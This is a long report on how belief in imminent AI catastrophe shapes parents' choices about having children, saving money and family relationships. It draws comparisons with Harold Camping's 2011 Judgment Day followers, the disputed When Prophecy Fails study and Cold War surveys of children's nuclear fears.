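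Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, thought that most human activity is "fake". She meant that someone may claim to be working on AI risk but be driven, moment by moment, by a wish to avoid feeling afraid or to feel important. She suspected that nearly everyone has a basic desire for children, often without being very aware of it, and that people who follow this desire are more likely to do real work.

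Salamon's theory is hard to test because outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody's work is "fake" in her sense. Habryka's is easier to test, and readers tried. One listed very successful people who were parents. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had his first child at about 29, and the computer scientists David Patterson and Judea Pearl had children in their twenties, before the work that won them Turing Awards.

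One reader replied that about 85% of people have children and roughly half of the rest are childless against their will, so only about 7% choose not to have any. A list of high achievers would therefore consist mostly of parents even if having children seriously hindered achievement. About 15% of the population never marries, compared with 27% of the scientists in one collection of biographies, which hints at such an effect. But scientists obsessed with work may be less likely to marry in the first place. Another reader proposed a better test, which would compare parents with infertile people who wanted children, because the infertile group didn't give up children for their careers.

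Many of the famous parents were fathers whose wives looked after the children. Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped feed much of the world, travelled constantly while his wife did nearly everything at home. We can learn little from his career about how having a child would affect the work of a woman running an AI safety team. One participant guessed that having children lowers a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, and was much less sure about men. That number is only an impression, but some reduction is plausible for women in couples who divide childcare traditionally.

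Several people, however, said that love of their children, or of the children they hoped to have, was a large part of why they worked on AI safety. Others thought that the children of worried parents might become AI safety researchers. That argument doesn't work for people who expect catastrophe soon, since a baby born in 2026 won't finish a first degree until the late 2040s.

Wise doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. She thinks it is equally reasonable to put the work first or to have children and get somewhat less work done, and she suggests spending heavily on childcare as a compromise. She believes most firmly that it would be corrosive for a field to treat giving up children as a sign of dedication. That seems right even for someone who accepts Habryka's argument, because many people doing this work already feel guilty about resting, and such a norm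 would make them feel much guiltier about having children.

### What AI leaders told an expectant father

The film director Daniel Roher put the question to the people building AI while his wife was pregnant with their first child. His documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-directed with Charlie Tyrell, played at Sundance in January 2026. Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Roher interviewed more than 40 experts, and that Tyrell was also expecting a child, with the two babies born a week apart.

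Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, was the gloomiest. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, reports that he advises against bringing any more children into the world. The company leaders disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Roher that he wasn't scared and was expecting a child in March. Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts* quotes him saying that he stayed up every night reading books about raising a child, and that children would never be smarter than AI in raw IQ. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called it "a great time to have a kid" and said she would probably have another. Hassabis also thought having children was a wonderful idea.

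Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more guarded. According to Lee's *AI era should you have children*, he said there was too much uncertainty to give a better answer than to do what you were going to do anyway, and he admitted that this was unsatisfying. His answer is close to Mowshowitz's advice and is probably the most candid of the four.

None of this is good evidence about how dangerous AI is. An executive who told couples not to have children because of AI would have to explain why he was building it. Altman's decision to become a father is only slightly better evidence than his words, because people with a high p(doom) have children too. The employee of Soares' institute described themselves as among the "doomiest" forecasters. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* mentions people working on AI risk who think that "their kids won't see high school", though they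 may have had their children before they began to think so.

### Does fear of the future put people off having children?

Few surveys, if any, seem to have asked whether fear of AI affects people's plans to have children. Researchers have studied the effect of climate fears much more, and that research is the closest substitute.

*Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) describes a 2020 survey by Schneider-Mayerson and Leong of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45. About 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having children, and 96% about how their existing, expected or hypothetical children would fare in a changed climate. The 96% figure is too high to be typical of Americans that age. Even among the young people Hickman and colleagues surveyed in ten countries, only 59% were very or extremely worried about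 climate change. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong's respondents probably included many people who were already thinking about climate change in relation to having children.

*Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (Dillarstone and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wider research, most of it from richer countries. According to Climate-ADAPT, a European Union website, the review found that people who were more concerned about the climate typically wanted fewer children or none. But *The association between women's climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts* found only a weak relationship between women's climate anxiety and their wish to avoid pregnancy. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite a study of about 300 young British adults that found no clear link between climate beliefs and plans for children. In a Chinese study they cite, young people concerned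 about the climate ranked it well below family income as an influence on their decision.

People who give the state of the world as a reason for not having children may also have other reasons. In 2024 the Pew Research Center published a survey that offered childless American adults ten reasons for not having children, and 26% of those under 50 called concern about the environment a major one. Cohen reanalysed the answers of 770 people in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (2026) and found that 93% of those who cited the environment also cited "the state of the world". Forty per cent of the sample gave at least one of these two reasons, but only 1.3% gave no other reason. Of the people worried about the world or the environment, 82% also said that they didn't like children, wanted to focus on other things or just didn't want any.

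Cohen takes this as strong evidence that environmental concern has little independent effect. He may be going too far, because someone could "just not want" children partly because the future frightens them, and would then choose both reasons. But his figures suggest that few people who would otherwise be eager parents are forgoing children only because of the climate. AI wasn't among the ten reasons, so anyone it had put off would probably have chosen the state of the world.

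### Do the worried have fewer births?

People who say they are hesitant to have children may still have them, so the best studies follow people for years and record births. Three of these studies, from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, have different results.

Powdthavee and colleagues followed 1,972 British adults who had no children when they answered questions about the environment in 2012–14. Six years later, about 24% had become parents. People with greener habits, such as using public transport and taking fewer flights, were less likely to have had a child. The researchers estimate that someone extremely committed to such habits had a 19% chance of having a child, compared with 29% for someone with almost no commitment to them. Only 58 of the 1,972 people were that far from the average in either direction. A more typical difference in habits corresponded to a drop of about 2.5 percentage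 points.

Powdthavee and colleagues also asked people eight questions about their opinions on climate change, including whether they expected a major environmental disaster soon, and combined the answers into a single score. That score had no clear link with later births, even though people's green habits predicted whether they had children. The researchers suggest that actions reveal commitment better than opinions do. They also suggest that people who value independence may prefer both a green lifestyle and a life without children, in which case the link with green habits need not involve fear of the future. Because the score combined eight questions, it could have hidden a real effect of expecting disaster.

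*Too worried about the environment to have children* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) used a German survey that asked people every year from 1984 to 2020 how worried they were about the environment. Among people born between 1965 and 2000, worry had no significant overall link with whether or when they had a first child, or with how many children they had by 40. In the older generations, who were young at the time of Chernobyl and acid rain, more worried people were less likely to become parents. The question was so general that someone worried about polluted rivers would have given the same answer as someone who expected civilisation to collapse.

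The Dutch study, *Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood* (Ivanova and Balbo, 2024), is closer to Yoreth's question. It found that people who thought the next generation faced a worse future were less likely to become parents. *Future fears*, a short account of the findings published by N-IUSSP, adds that people may forgo parenthood because of the state of the world even when they feel secure about their own future. This is the best sign that expectations about a child's life, rather than general concern about the planet, affect births. But a worse future could mean expensive housing rather than catastrophe, and people who don't want children anyway may find it easier to be pessimistic about the next generation.

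All three studies looked at who has a first child, and only the German one also counted how many children people had. Cohen warns that people's reasons for having no children may be very different from their reasons for stopping at one. The British study would have excluded Kokotajlo, because he was already a parent when he decided not to have another child.

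## What happens in a family when only one member believes, and when the predicted date passes?

Couples usually decide together whether to have a child, how much to save and where to live, but partners may estimate the chance of catastrophe very differently. Suppose a woman puts it at 90% within ten years and her husband puts it at 1%. She wants to spend their savings on a year off with the children while there is still time, and he wants to pay off the mortgage. Each plan is reasonable given that person's estimate, so the couple can't settle the argument by redoing the calculations.

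A couple who disagree about the forecast can split their money, but it is harder to compromise about where to live. The forum contributor who spent two-thirds of his time in San Francisco because of his timelines had a wife and child in Boston. They had to live with the consequences whether or not his wife agreed with him.

People who think AI is likely to kill their parents have a reason to warn them. The parents may feel that their child is preaching, especially if they have heard the warning before and can do nothing about it. The content writer who spent her free time looking up other people's p(doom) found that her family thought the subject ridiculous. Chang, the researcher in Igor Ivanov's case study, felt like a stranger at a family party. Some believers presumably stop mentioning the subject, which avoids arguments with relatives they see only occasionally. Silence is harder to keep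 up in a marriage, because a husband who has stopped paying into his pension will eventually have to explain why.

The warnings of September 2026 may have made relatives more willing to listen to some believers, because senior staff at an AI company were now saying the same thing, although the president was calling it a hoax.

Nobody seems to have measured how often believing in AI doom leads to arguments, estrangement or divorce. In Spencer Greenberg's survey of people in high-impact jobs, 28% reported relationship difficulties, but long hours can cause those too, and not all the respondents worked on AI. The first-person accounts come almost entirely from believers. Their spouses and parents probably don't post on the same forums, and might describe the same arguments differently.

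Reporters talked to relatives in the case of Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011.

### Waiting for 21 May 2011

Camping was a retired civil engineer who answered listeners' questions about the Bible on Family Radio, a Christian network he had co-founded. He had already predicted that Christ would return in September 1994. By 2008 he was teaching that the rapture would come on 21 May 2011. At 6 p.m. local time in each time zone, an earthquake would open the graves and true believers would rise to heaven. Everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world on 21 October.

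The movement had no membership list, but *May 21st Movement* (Sarno, 2021) estimates from donations and online activity that three to five thousand people worldwide gave it significant time or money. One New York transit driver quit his job to hand out Judgment Day leaflets in Laos. Other followers donated retirement savings or college funds towards more than 5,000 billboards, according to MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (2011).

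Some couples agreed about the date. NPR's *Is The End Nigh?* (2011) describes Adrienne Martinez, who was 27 and had planned to go to medical school. She and her husband Joel left their jobs in New York to spend the time they believed was left with their baby daughter. By early May they were renting a house in Orlando, with a second child due in June, and had budgeted to have no money left on the 21st. Because they agreed, they didn't argue about money, but neither of them made the case for saving any.

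Kevin Brown owned a nutrition and wellness business in New Jersey or nearby. His wife and several young children did not share his belief, and it had caused a rift in the marriage. He told NPR that the Bible had predicted this too, as a test of whether he loved God more than his family. His wife therefore could not change his mind, because her objections confirmed what he expected. He also believed that God would hold him responsible for anybody he failed to warn. As the date approached, he was crying over his loved ones one minute and elated the next.

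His friend Brian Haubert, a single 33-year-old actuary, was having a much easier time. He no longer worried about retirement or losing his job, and described himself as more carefree. But he was sad that his friends and family thought he was crazy, and he feared for them. Both men seem to have looked forward to the end of the world and to have been distressed mostly by other people's disbelief.

The best-known family were the Carsons of Maryland, whom The New York Times profiled two days before the date. *Avoiding Guilt by Association*, a commentary in the Catholic magazine New Oxford Review, retells their story. Over two years, Abby Haddad Carson quit her job, her husband Robert stopped working on the house, and the couple went on "mission trips" to warn strangers. They also stopped saving for college for their three teenagers, who didn't believe the prediction.

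Joseph, who was 14, was so embarrassed that he kept his friends at a distance. He also stopped trying to work out what he wanted to do with his life, because his parents, his main source of support, didn't care. Their belief in a shortened future demotivated him even though he didn't share it. Grace, who was 16, said her mother had told her she was "not going to get into heaven". This upset her at first, but she accepted that her mother honestly believed it. Abby said she was afraid that her children might be left behind.

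New Oxford Review is probably unfair to call Camping a fraud. Sarno found that Camping took no pay from Family Radio, had lent or given it large sums over the years, and sincerely expected the world to end. Camping also advised followers not to make rash decisions, sell their belongings or burn bridges. But when NPR asked about his plans for 22 May, he said there was "no Plan B", and followers who believed him had little reason to keep a job or a savings account.

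### What happened to the believers afterwards

Some followers waited for the rapture alongside relatives who didn't believe. NPR's *Doomsday Believers Cope With An Intact World* (2011) reports that most of the followers a reporter had profiled didn't answer the phone the day after the predicted date. One man, his voice shaking, hoped the date was off by a day. Another said that their prayers had persuaded God to wait. Tom Evans, a board member of Family Radio, admitted that they had misunderstood the Bible. He hoped the network would repay people who had given it their savings, but couldn't promise that it would.

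Harold Camping returned to the air on the Monday after his predicted date, 21 May 2011. He said that the judgement had happened spiritually, and therefore invisibly, that no one else could be saved, and that the world would still end on 21 October. For a believer with an unbelieving family, this was arguably worse news than the predicted earthquake, because it meant the family had missed their last chance of salvation. Believers also no longer had a reason to try to convert their relatives, which may have reduced arguments in some homes that summer.

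The journalist Tom Bartlett got to know about a dozen believers before May and kept in touch with those who would still talk to him. In Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*, he reports that people who had staked less on the prediction tended to give it up and return to normal life, while those who had risked almost everything looked for ways to rescue it. One engineer had spent well over half a million dollars, most of his retirement savings, on newspaper advertisements and a motorhome painted with warnings. He asked Bartlett how everything they had learned could be a lie.

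After the May date passed, a father of three who worked in finance apologised on Facebook to the friends he had tried to convert. He began to believe again as the October date approached, and when that passed too he told Bartlett, "I think I was part of a cult." He worried most about how his sons would cope, since they were old enough to understand what had been going on. He and his wife joked that the boys would grow up to describe them as the crazy parents who thought the world was going to end.

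A young musician did worse. He had given up music, quit his job and put his life on hold for four years. He had also lost friends over the belief, and it had caused a rift in his family. A year later he hadn't opened his Bible for months and was unsure what he believed. Another engineer, in his twenties, insisted that he had never claimed to be certain about May. He seemed genuinely surprised when Bartlett read him the transcript of their earlier interview, in which he had said he was certain.

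These stories show that people can recover from being wrong, but a dozen believers are too few to show how common recovery is, and those whose families had broken up may have been the least willing to talk. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Camping's followers separated from their partners, before or after the date.

Bartlett's pattern also has two possible explanations. Giving away one's savings may make it harder to admit a mistake, or the people who gave everything may have been the most certain to begin with and would have kept believing anyway. If the first explanation is right, a wife who persuades her husband to keep his job protects the family's income and also makes it easier for him to change his mind later.

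### Does a failed prophecy strengthen belief?

The idea that failure can strengthen a belief comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages warning of a great flood on 21 December 1954, from which flying saucers would rescue her followers. No saucers arrived. Early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

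According to the book, the group had avoided publicity but then began to seek it. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. He argued that Martin's followers had given up too much to accept that they were wrong, so they eased the discomfort by trying to convince other people. The psychologists expected this only when believers were deeply committed and had other believers around to support them.

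In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that this account is false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had published her prophecy in a magazine, and the group planned a book. Martin had tried to win over local high school students, which annoyed their parents and the police. An observer who visited on Christmas Day, four days after the failure, saw no recruiting.

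The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead replied with a speech that included "I can't afford to doubt", a line writers have quoted ever since as an example of belief surviving contrary evidence. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

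Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who did not start recruiting after their predicted disaster failed to happen. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions made recruitment harder. A small Baha'i sect lost members and enthusiasm after a prediction failed in 1980, but its leader continued making predictions and had set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters by 1995.

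Some scholars accept that recruitment falls but still think most groups survive. Kelly disputes this in an earlier review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), partly because surviving groups are much easier to find and study than defunct ones. An influential 1985 article gave five examples of survival. By Kelly's account, two of those groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

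Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly argues in his paper that only continued belief in that prophecy should count, since the book applied the same standard to earlier sects.

Kelly is convincing about the recruiting and the interference, but less so when he says that Martin recanted. She told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. That sounds less like admitting an error than like forgetting what she had predicted, as the young engineer forgot what he had said about May. She spent the rest of her life passing on what she said were messages from space. A husband who expects to have his wife back once the date passes may therefore be disappointed,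 because she might give up the date and still believe in the spacemen.

Camping's followers fit neither account neatly. Many kept believing after May, as Festinger would have predicted, but they stopped preaching, which he would not have expected. They also had a second date to wait for, and Sarno reports that the movement scattered after that date passed.

The dispute also matters to AI safety writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* draws on *When Prophecy Fails*, as the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out. Yudkowsky argued that when events contradict a group's beliefs, the doubters leave first, so those who remain are on average more extreme. This could be true even if Festinger was wrong, because departures can raise the average level of conviction without anyone becoming more convinced. Bartlett's observation that the less committed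 gave up first is some evidence for it.

Festinger's papers also record an intervention by Laughead's sister, who feared that he and his wife were neglecting their children and asked for a social worker to check on them. A psychologist came, but one of the researchers' paid observers, who was posing as a believer and helping to look after the children, told the psychologist to stop investigating until the observer had spoken to her boss. The university dropped the matter. After the flood failed to arrive, a court took custody of the youngest daughter while Laughead faced accusations of insanity. His sister may have been right to worry, but his son blamed her.

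### Is AI doom another end-times movement?

Critics often say that AI doomers are one more group predicting the end of the world, and they do have real similarities to Camping's followers. Engineers were especially common among those followers, and Bartlett met several, along with two financial planners and a mathematics student. The followers liked intricate arguments that were hard to summarise and therefore hard to refute, and worked on them together in online forums. They also felt a duty to warn people. Haubert had stopped thinking about his 401(k), much as Nate Soares has stopped paying into his.

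The usual defence of p(doom) is that it is a probability, whereas Camping's followers were certain. The young engineer told Bartlett that even 99.9% was too low, because it left room for error. NPR asked a dozen followers about the possibility that nothing would happen, and all of them said that even considering this would offend God. One LessWrong commenter argues that any estimate of AI risk should include the chance that the estimate itself is wrong, and that Camping's listeners should have thought of this too.

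That defence works well for someone whose p(doom) is 20%. It works less well for Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99.99%, because a person who believed that figure and expected the end soon would have almost as little reason to save money as the Martinezes had.

Both doomers and Camping have revised their forecasts. Camping moved his date from 1994 to May 2011 and then relied on October. When and why a forecaster makes a revision matters. Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for superintelligence to 2029 before 2027, the year in the title of his AI 2027 scenario, had begun. Because his forecast was a median, he had always given about even odds of a later arrival. Camping changed his account of 21 May only after the day had passed, and he didn't give up the prophecy. Still, a forecaster whose date keeps moving back as it gets closer deserves less trust.

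The arguments also have different bases. Camping relied on numerical codes he believed he had found in the Bible, and most biblical scholars rejected the whole exercise. The case for AI risk depends partly on claims researchers can test, such as whether anyone can reliably control what an AI system aims at. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger, but neither explains the disagreement by saying that God has not opened the other's eyes. Still, most people who accept either man's view are in much the same position as Camping's radio listeners, because they can't check it themselves.

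For families, the most important difference may be who gets saved. Camping's prophecy divided households into those who would go to heaven and those who would not, so Grace Carson's mother could tell her she wouldn't get in. A father who expects AI to kill everyone thinks he and his daughter face the same fate, and that she has done nothing to deserve it. Camping's followers also thought God had fixed the date, whereas this father usually thinks people could still prevent the catastrophe. That gives him some hope, but also a reason to be at work when his family would like him at home.

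A closer religious parallel might be the many ordinary Christians who, as Bartlett points out, also expect Christ to return but don't claim to know when. Most of them keep their jobs and save for retirement. But few would put the chance of his return within ten years at 50%, so even they are not a very close match for people with a high p(doom).

These comparisons cannot settle whether AI is dangerous. Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to compare them. The record gives good reason to distrust prophets who name a day, but much less reason to dismiss an argument about a new technology.

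### No 22 May

People who are uncertain about a prediction have less reason to do anything ruinous. The Martinezes' budget made sense only if they were sure of the date, and a couple who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% would have good reason to keep some money back. A fixed date can also be frightening in itself. Apocalypse Confidential's *I Was A Teenage Rapture Prepper*, whose writer belonged until the age of 15 to a group awaiting 21 May, describes knowing the exact day as even more terrifying than knowing that everyone might die.

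But the passing of a predicted date can also end the argument, at least for some families. By 22 October 2011 the father of three could see that he had been wrong, and he and his wife could start joking about it. The spouse of someone with a high p(doom) may never get such a day, because if nothing has happened by 2030, the believer can reasonably say that they only ever claimed catastrophe was likely.

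Quiet years should still lower a believer's confidence. For example, a person might be evenly split between thinking that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within ten years and thinking that the worry is a mistake. If the worry is right, and the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the ten years, the chance of getting through the first five is only about 50%. Five quiet years should therefore cut the person's confidence in the worry from 50% to about 33%, and nine should cut it to about 9%. In practice, a frightening new AI model could raise it again at any point.

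Forecasts also move earlier, as Kokotajlo's had when he decided against a second child. Nobody seems to have studied how readers respond when a forecaster they follow changes a date, or whether the readers' partners feel relieved when the date is pushed later. A partner who has already agreed to move house or give up on having a child because of the old forecast might instead be furious.

Couples could set their own date for reviewing a decision, for example by agreeing to keep paying into the pension until 2031 and then reconsider. This would help only if the believer said in advance what they expected to see by then, and accepted that not seeing it would be a reason to worry less.

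## What does the belief do to parents, and does it harm their children?

A couple can agree to revisit their pension in 2031, but their children will be growing up in the meantime. One morning in September 2026, Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, DC, hugged her four-year-old goodbye at school. Walking home, she scrolled through posts in which people who work on AI warned of human extinction, and a block from the school she stopped abruptly.

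Kinder already knew a lot about AI. She had been a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and had left to start an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. But she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", according to the CNN report *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026). She now wants other mothers to organise. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish retelling of the CNN interviews, says she suggested the name Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk for a group.

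The name recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which an American woman founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Kinder would have to recruit mothers before any of them had lost a child. That may be hard, since most voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely did not name AI as a top issue. But a mother may be easier to recruit than those voters if she is thinking about her own four-year-old.

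Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, became frightened of superintelligent computers after her son was born. When she was deciding whether to have a child, she thought for a long time about climate change but didn't consider such computers. Her mother's view that life was worth repeating helped persuade her. Three and a half years later, the fear is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a group of people is holding everyone else hostage.

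Black had weighed the dangers she knew about, as a careful prospective parent can. Her complaint about hostage-taking is partly about other people's behaviour, and she could make it even if she thought the chance of catastrophe was only 5%. This fits the link Hickman and colleagues found between feeling betrayed by governments and having negative thoughts about the climate.

According to Kalaycı, some mothers now ask on online forums what it meant to bring their children into this world. They feel guilty about a decision they can no longer change. Another mother travelled from North Carolina to Washington to tell her representatives that AI development should stop.

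CNN published these interviews less than three weeks after the warnings, so they show how some mothers reacted to a shock but not how they will feel in a year, when they may have got used to the idea. The interviews also don't show how common this fear is, because a reporter who looks for frightened parents will find them. Kalaycı quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, but that figure is for Americans in general and doesn't show whether parents are more afraid than other people.

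Many parents worry about AI for reasons other than existential catastrophe. ABS-CBN's *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI* describes Adam Tal, an Israeli marketing executive with sons aged seven and nine, who was "very worried" in 2025 about deepfakes and about threats nobody had trained him to spot. Tal can teach his sons to be suspicious of a video, but Black can't teach a three-year-old anything that would help him survive a superintelligence.

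### Parents who already knew the arguments

Parents in the AI safety community have often had years to get used to the idea, but some describe a similar shock. One had decided long ago that the earliest plausible date for superhuman AI was some time between 2025 and 2045. It had seemed abstract, like the science fiction they enjoyed. Then 2025 came, and they realised that it might happen to their own family within the years covered by their plans for their children's college. The shock seems to have come from the date getting closer rather than from a new argument.

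Kinder's reaction and this parent's both fit the idea that people feel little about extinction because it is abstract, and feel more once they can picture a particular person dying. But having children doesn't always make the danger vivid. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that she mostly imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She takes the alternatives seriously but finds them hard to picture.

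Parenthood might also protect people. Parents have fewer free evenings than the content writer had to look up other people's p(doom), and caring for young children interrupts rumination. Nobody seems to have compared believers who have children with believers who don't.

### What children know about it

One of Wise's children became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to look out of the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI and a bit more about engineered diseases, but in 2024 Wise thought her children couldn't really imagine anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. Climate change and the loss of panda habitats worried them more, because they had heard more about those from people outside the family.

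Wise is more worried about AI than most mothers are, but her children were afraid for the pandas. This is only one family, but it shows how little a parent's private opinion may affect what her children fear.

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking children whether they expect AI to cause extinction, even since September 2026. The closest surveys are of young adults. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports for Pew that young Americans have become more concerned about AI and worry that it will take jobs. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, describes suspicion, mistrust and fatalism about AI among 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34. In that poll, 3% said they had lost a job to AI, and 24% knew somebody who had been affected. Young adults can be fatalistic about finding work without expecting to die early, so neither survey is strong evidence about children's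 fear of death.

Children have been through something like this before, however. Researchers spent much of the Cold War asking them about nuclear weapons.

### What nuclear-era researchers asked

Sibylle Escalona, a psychologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, wanted to know whether the nuclear danger affected what children expected of the future. She didn't mention nuclear war to them, to avoid suggesting the idea. According to Ross (1984), she asked for some of the ways in which the world would be different in ten years, and 70% brought up the possibility of nuclear war.

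Escalona (1964) analysed the answers of 311 children aged 10 to 17. Just over a third came from schools and community centres in very poor areas, where many of the children were Puerto Rican or Black. Another third came from lower-middle-class and middle-class schools and camps, and about 100 came from private schools attended by children from well-off, intellectual families.

Private-school pupils were surely a much smaller share of the city's children than of this sample (100 of 311), so the 70% doesn't describe young New Yorkers in general. But it can't have come only from homes where parents discussed foreign policy. If the figure refers to these 311 children, about 218 mentioned nuclear war. Even if all 100 private-school pupils did, so did 118 of the other 211, which is more than half.

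A bigger weakness is that a child who says there might be a nuclear war in the next ten years doesn't necessarily expect one or feel afraid. The question was also about the world, so it invited answers about world events. Other researchers recorded whether American college students brought up nuclear war as an important issue in their own lives. Fewer than 8% did in 1965, and about 18% did when a later team repeated the exercise in 1986. The students were older than Escalona's children, but I suspect they mentioned war less often mostly because they were asked about their own lives.

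Later surveys were often more direct. In one, researchers asked 1,143 pupils at public and private high schools in three American cities, "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" A pupil who had never thought about the threat would have had to reject the question. Some answers were still thoughtful. One pupil wrote that the threat had shown them how stupid some adults could be, and that it sometimes made them think their life might end sooner than they would like.

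The Harvard Crimson (1984) describes several smaller surveys. A high school senior in Newton, Massachusetts, got answers from 950 schoolmates, and a physician in Akron, Ohio, handed out questionnaires to more than 700 students. A California paediatrician surveyed nearly 1,000 junior and senior high school students and hid the question about nuclear war among 20 items so that they couldn't easily guess the topic. His method is much better, because pupils who know that a survey is about nuclear war may feel they ought to be worried about it.

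### Were the researchers campaigning?

Many of the people who publicised these results wanted disarmament, or wrote for readers who did. The psychiatrist John Mack, a leading figure in this research, told a congressional committee in 1983 that children's worry had been growing since 1975, along with the arms race. Ross's article appeared in a Canadian peace newspaper. If nuclear weapons were making children suffer, that was a strong argument for disarmament, and a researcher who hoped to find suffering might easily write a question that assumed it.

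A researcher's politics can't change what a child wrote on a form, though, and someone who wanted to prove that children were fine could have written an equally slanted question. It makes sense to give less weight to the surveys that asked leading questions. Escalona's finding is still fairly credible by that standard, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of fear. The rise among college students is also still credible, because both teams used the same measure.

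The study that comes closest to measuring a doom belief is from West Germany. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* reports that researchers questioned 3,499 children and teenagers aged 9 to 18 in 1985. Fifty-three per cent of the girls and 47% of the boys believed that Germany would be involved in a nuclear war within the next fifteen or twenty years. The researchers asked what children expected and by when, whereas the Finnish researchers asked pupils only how often they were afraid. The article is obviously sympathetic to the frightened children, and it does not say how the researchers chose their sample.

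If these figures are roughly right, about half of West German children expected a nuclear war before they reached middle age. Most of them must have carried on with ordinary life, because teachers and doctors could hardly have missed it if the expectation had made half of all children ill. So believing that catastrophe is near probably doesn't severely harm most children, at least when half of their classmates believe it too.

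This argument can't rule out harm to a minority. Poikolainen and colleagues found that Finnish pupils who were frequently afraid of nuclear war had more mental disorders five years later, though most of those pupils did not score as having one. They also mention an older argument that worrying about nuclear war goes with good mental health. Both could be true, because worried teenagers differ. Some read the newspaper, care about other people and join protests, while others lie awake listening for aircraft. A survey that measures only whether they worry groups them together.

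The review *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War* found many studies of adolescents, hardly any of young children and only a few of how families responded to the threat. Research since the Cold War has not filled the gap on young children. The recent review *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* found 22 articles that measured beliefs about nuclear weapons with validated scales, about 8% of the total. It mentions one scale for children, which measured whether they thought nuclear war was possible.

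Researchers have recently studied children's drawings and writing instead of giving them questionnaires. The University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children’s Nuclear Anxiety* describes a study of archived drawings and poems. The children were responding to the subject of war in general, yet some of them portrayed nuclear war as a threat to the whole planet. Like Escalona's question, this approach has the advantage that nobody prompted the children to mention nuclear weapons. But children who write poems about war may be unusually thoughtful or worried, and a child may draw a mushroom cloud because it looks dramatic.

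### How a parent's fear could reach a child

Anxious parents tend to have anxious children, and genes are part of the reason. A father who has worried about everything since he was ten may pass on that tendency even if he never mentions AI, so his daughter's anxiety may have nothing to do with his belief in a coming catastrophe. A fair test would compare children whose parents are equally anxious but differ in whether they expect a catastrophe.

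Children can also learn to fear something by watching a parent react to it with fear, which psychologists call modelling. A four-year-old who can't follow an argument about aligning superintelligence can still see that his mother has gone quiet and keeps looking at her phone. Kinder's children were already at school when she stopped in the street. If she had read the same posts at breakfast, they would have seen her reaction without knowing what it was about, and a young child may well assume it was about them.

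Modelling probably passes on a fear of AI less effectively than a fear of dogs or thunderstorms. A child who sees her father flinch at every dog learns what to be afraid of, and she soon meets another dog. If he worries about superintelligence, she only sees him worrying at a laptop, so she may learn that he is unhappy, or that the future is frightening, without learning to fear AI.

Children also learn fears from what people tell them, which is how most people come to fear extinction. The fear doesn't have to come from their own parents. Time's *Gary’s daddy says Krewship is going to blow all our houses up* takes its title from a Cold War child's remark about the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Gary's father had told Gary, who told this child from another family. The child got Khrushchev's name wrong but understood that their houses might be destroyed. Other children were telling each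 other that the snow was poisoned.

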